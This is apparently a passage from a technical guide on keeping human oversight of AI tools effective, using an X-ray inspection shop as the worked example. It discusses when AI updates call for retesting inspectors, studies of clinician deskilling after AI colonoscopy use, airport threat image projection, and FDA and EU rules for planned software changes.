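The catch rate in a test report applies only to one version of the AI, used by one group of people under one set of working conditions. All of these change after approval. In the X-ray shop, the developer may release an update, some of the inspectors who took the test may retire, and the workload may rise above 15 images an hour during a busy summer. The shop should decide in advance which changes require a new test.

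### An update that improves the AI and worsens the result

Suppose an update halves the share of damaged parts that the AI wrongly clears, from 2% to 1%. The shop tests its inspectors again and finds that their catch rate has fallen from 90% to 75%:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged parts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI wrongly clears | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Inspectors' catch rate | 90% | 75% |
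| Damaged parts released | 200 (0.20%) | 250 (0.25%) |
| Minimum catch rate | 90% | 80% |

The AI now makes half as many errors, but the combined system fails the safety assessment, which allows an uncaught error rate of at most 0.2%. With the AI's error rate at 1%, the minimum catch rate has dropped to 80% (1 − 0.2 ÷ 1), but the inspectors catch only 75%. When an AI's error rate halves, users' miss rate can double before the benefit is gone. Here it rose two and a half times, from 10% to 25%.

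The catch rate may have fallen because the update fixed the easy errors and left the hard ones, but that can't explain why the shop releases more damaged parts. If the update only removed errors, and inspectors checked the remaining images as carefully as before, they would miss at most the same 200. The extra 50 must come from errors that the old version didn't make, or from less careful checking. Testers can tell which by running both versions on the same archived images. If the new version makes hardly any new errors, the inspectors are checking less carefully.

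With 1% of parts damaged, an inspector used to encounter a wrong clearance about every 42 shifts and now encounters one about every 83. The prevalence effect is therefore probably stronger, and four months of correct clearances would make most people trust the AI more.

The shop should test the new version before releasing it, keeping the old one in service until it has the result, and test again after a few months of normal work. The first test can show whether inspectors catch the new version's errors, but the second is needed because their habits will take weeks to change. The test also becomes harder to prepare, because finding 100 real wrong clearances now takes about 10,000 images of damaged parts instead of 5,000.

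### Which changes call for a retest

A full retest repeats the whole seeded-error test. A partial retest covers only what has changed, such as one kind of error or the newly hired inspectors. If no retest is needed, the shop records why the old result still applies.

| Change | Sign | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| An update brings new kinds of error | The new version wrongly clears archived parts with damage that the test didn't cover | Full |
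| An update changes the mix of errors already tested | The shares of cracks and corrosion among the wrong clearances shift | Partial: reweight the old catch rates and confirm them in a small trial |
| The AI becomes more accurate and users check less | Inspectors spend less time on each image, or hold fewer sound parts | Partial: hide seeded errors in daily work |
| Users lose skill | Inspectors find less damage when they read images without the AI | Partial: seeded errors for the current inspectors |
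| New users arrive | The roster lists inspectors who joined after the test | Partial for new inspectors with the same qualification, full for a different user group |
| Workload rises | The log shows more than 15 images an hour | Partial: test at the new pace |
| An update changes neither outputs nor display | Both versions give identical outputs on the archive, and the screens match | None |

If a partial retest gives a worse result than the original test, a full one should follow.

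The workload limit applies to short peaks as well as to permanent increases. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport screeners whose performance fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high.

If the developer releases ten updates that each differ only slightly from the one before, the shop might never retest, even though the tenth makes quite different errors from the tested version. The shop should therefore compare every update with the version its inspectors last tested.

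The AI's errors can also change without an update. If the shop starts to inspect parts made of a new material, the same software may fail in new ways, and inspectors are unlikely to notice the change from single images. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a deployed model for predicting sepsis that did poorly in an independent evaluation, and reports that routine use had not revealed the decline in its calibration. The shop can assign this work using Gaube and colleagues' three layers of oversight, in which inspectors correct single outputs in real time, someone else looks for drift across many outputs, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The person who looks for drift should also watch for the signs in the table and have the authority to call for a retest.

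### Evidence on skill loss

People who use an AI system every day may become worse at doing the task themselves, and therefore at catching the AI's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

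They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but there were so few that the data are also consistent with a fall of almost half.

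The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues list the same limitation and explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They also note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

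Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits would be no better for patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to a letter about it from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

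Two other studies found no loss:

| Study | Design | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 endoscopists, three months before and after the introduction of AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway | 13 endoscopists, before AI, with AI and after its removal | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Japan | One centre, three years, AI in half the rooms | Did not decline |

The Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary, since they measured performance after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But their result doesn't rule out a loss. Among the experienced endoscopists, the share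 was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed, and the confidence interval for the comparison is also consistent with a fall to about 23%.

The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

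The evidence that inspectors will lose skill is worrying but too mixed to be conclusive. None of these studies measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors, so the size of any effect on the catch rate is unknown. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

The X-ray shop could audit its inspectors twice a year by having them read a set of archived images without the AI. A small audit will detect only a large loss. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 85% to 75% in the share of damage inspectors find, the shop needs roughly 250 readings of damaged parts in each audit, even if all readings are independent.

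The first audit should take place before the AI goes into service. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, over the same months, they found them in 25.3% of patients when using AI and 22.4% when not. The later figures alone would suggest that AI had improved detection. A shop that first measures its inspectors' unaided performance after a year of AI use could likewise mistake a decline in that performance for a gain from the AI.

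### How airports test screeners during daily work

Threat image projection is the most developed example of testing people with hidden errors during their normal work. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed how to test people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure for cabin baggage:

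1. The software projects a fictional weapon or bomb into the images of 1% to 4% of bags.
2. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button.
3. The system tells her immediately whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, she examines the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The system records whether she detected the projected item.

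Projection measures how well screeners detect threats, gives them feedback, and shows them threats more often so that they keep looking.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many a screener must see before her score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them.

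A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. Their formula for a test that is k times as long shows what this requires:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If a screener's catch rate has a reliability of 0.7 after 100 threats, it would take about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If the X-ray shop hides one error a week in each inspector's work, testing an inspector on even 100 errors would take almost two years. With ten inspectors, the shop could still track the team's catch rate, but it should not discipline anyone based on a few months' results.

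The scores also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is important evidence that projection measures a useful skill, but it doesn't show that a screener who detects 90% of projected threats would detect 90% of real ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a moderate correlation with covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

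Projection has known weaknesses. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the projected images look unrealistic. The usual score is also just a hit rate, which a screener can raise by pressing the button more often. Hofer recommends using measures from signal detection theory instead of the hit rate alone. Some systems for checked baggage make this possible by also inserting complete images of harmless bags, which give a false alarm rate.

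The projected threats also change the performance they measure, because screeners who see a fictional weapon in 3% of bags are probably more alert than they would be if they saw only real ones. If the X-ray shop reaches its required catch rate only with hidden errors in the daily work, it has to keep inserting them, and the safety assessment should list them as part of the system.

### Using hidden errors in medicine and maintenance

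Copying threat image projection directly would be dangerous. A false threat added to the image of a real bag leads, at worst, to an unnecessary search. An equivalent test of AI oversight would hide a correct AI warning about a real patient or manufactured part, and a user who missed the problem could send the patient home or release the part. Testers should therefore insert complete archived cases with known answers, as in the mammogram study, and never alter the AI's output for a live case.

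Even archived cases are safe only under certain conditions:

- Engineers must verify the functions that keep test cases out of real records and block any action on them, as they would any other safety function.
- The user must learn that a case was a test after she has finished her normal response, and before anyone else acts on it. If she could find out earlier, she might treat real errors as tests.
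- Test cases must not delay urgent work. A hospital should not insert one while an emergency scan is waiting.
- The cases must contain errors that the current version of the AI makes, so the testers have to replace them after an update that changes its errors.
- The test must not depend on a patient or object that the user expects to see. A radiologist who works only from images can read an archived scan without noticing anything odd, but a doctor performing a colonoscopy cannot examine an archived patient.

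The airport machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so the findings are about people searching unaided. Before relying on hidden errors to monitor AI oversight, a hospital or repair shop should check whether the catch rate agrees with that of a full seeded-error test.

### Planned software changes and approval

Approval rules separate changes that need a new review from those that don't. In the United States, the manufacturer of a device cleared through the FDA's usual route must file a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for an AI system that the manufacturer retrains every few months, so Congress created another option in 2022. If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each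 time.

The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. For the CT tool that looks for bleeding, they might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model twice a year on new scans, with the same display and intended use |
| Modification protocol | How to collect the scans, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the criteria it must meet |
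| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks |

The law does not require new tests with users for every change under such a plan. It lets the FDA require performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. Whether radiologists take part in a new test therefore depends on the protocol the manufacturer writes and the FDA accepts. The rules on human factors submissions focus largely on the interface, so they don't guarantee a new test with users either.

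A protocol that tests only the algorithm could allow an update that makes patients less safe. It might typically require that the new version miss no more bleeds than the old one. The update in the X-ray shop would pass the equivalent test because it halved the AI's errors, yet the shop would release more damaged parts.

A manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch missed bleeds should add a criterion for the combined result of the tool and the radiologists. For example, the protocol could require radiologists to pass a new seeded-error test before release if more than 10% of the new version's misses are bleeds that the last user-tested version found. It could also require that, after three months of use, the share of bleeds that both the tool and the radiologists miss be no higher than 0.2%. The FDA can then review these requirements before the first update, and the manufacturer can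 budget for the tests.

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Here too, the provider has to decide whether the documented limits cover only the AI's accuracy or also how well users catch its errors.

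In aviation, the authority's involvement depends largely on whether a design change is minor or major, and engineers analyse which parts of the approved evidence it affects. The traceability table for the X-ray tool shows how this analysis can include users. The oversight requirement for cracks, O1, follows from the AI requirement A1, so engineers can trace a change in how often or how the AI misses cracks to O1, its test cases and the last result. If the developer had traced A1 only to software tests, the analysis would not cover whether inspectors still catch the errors.
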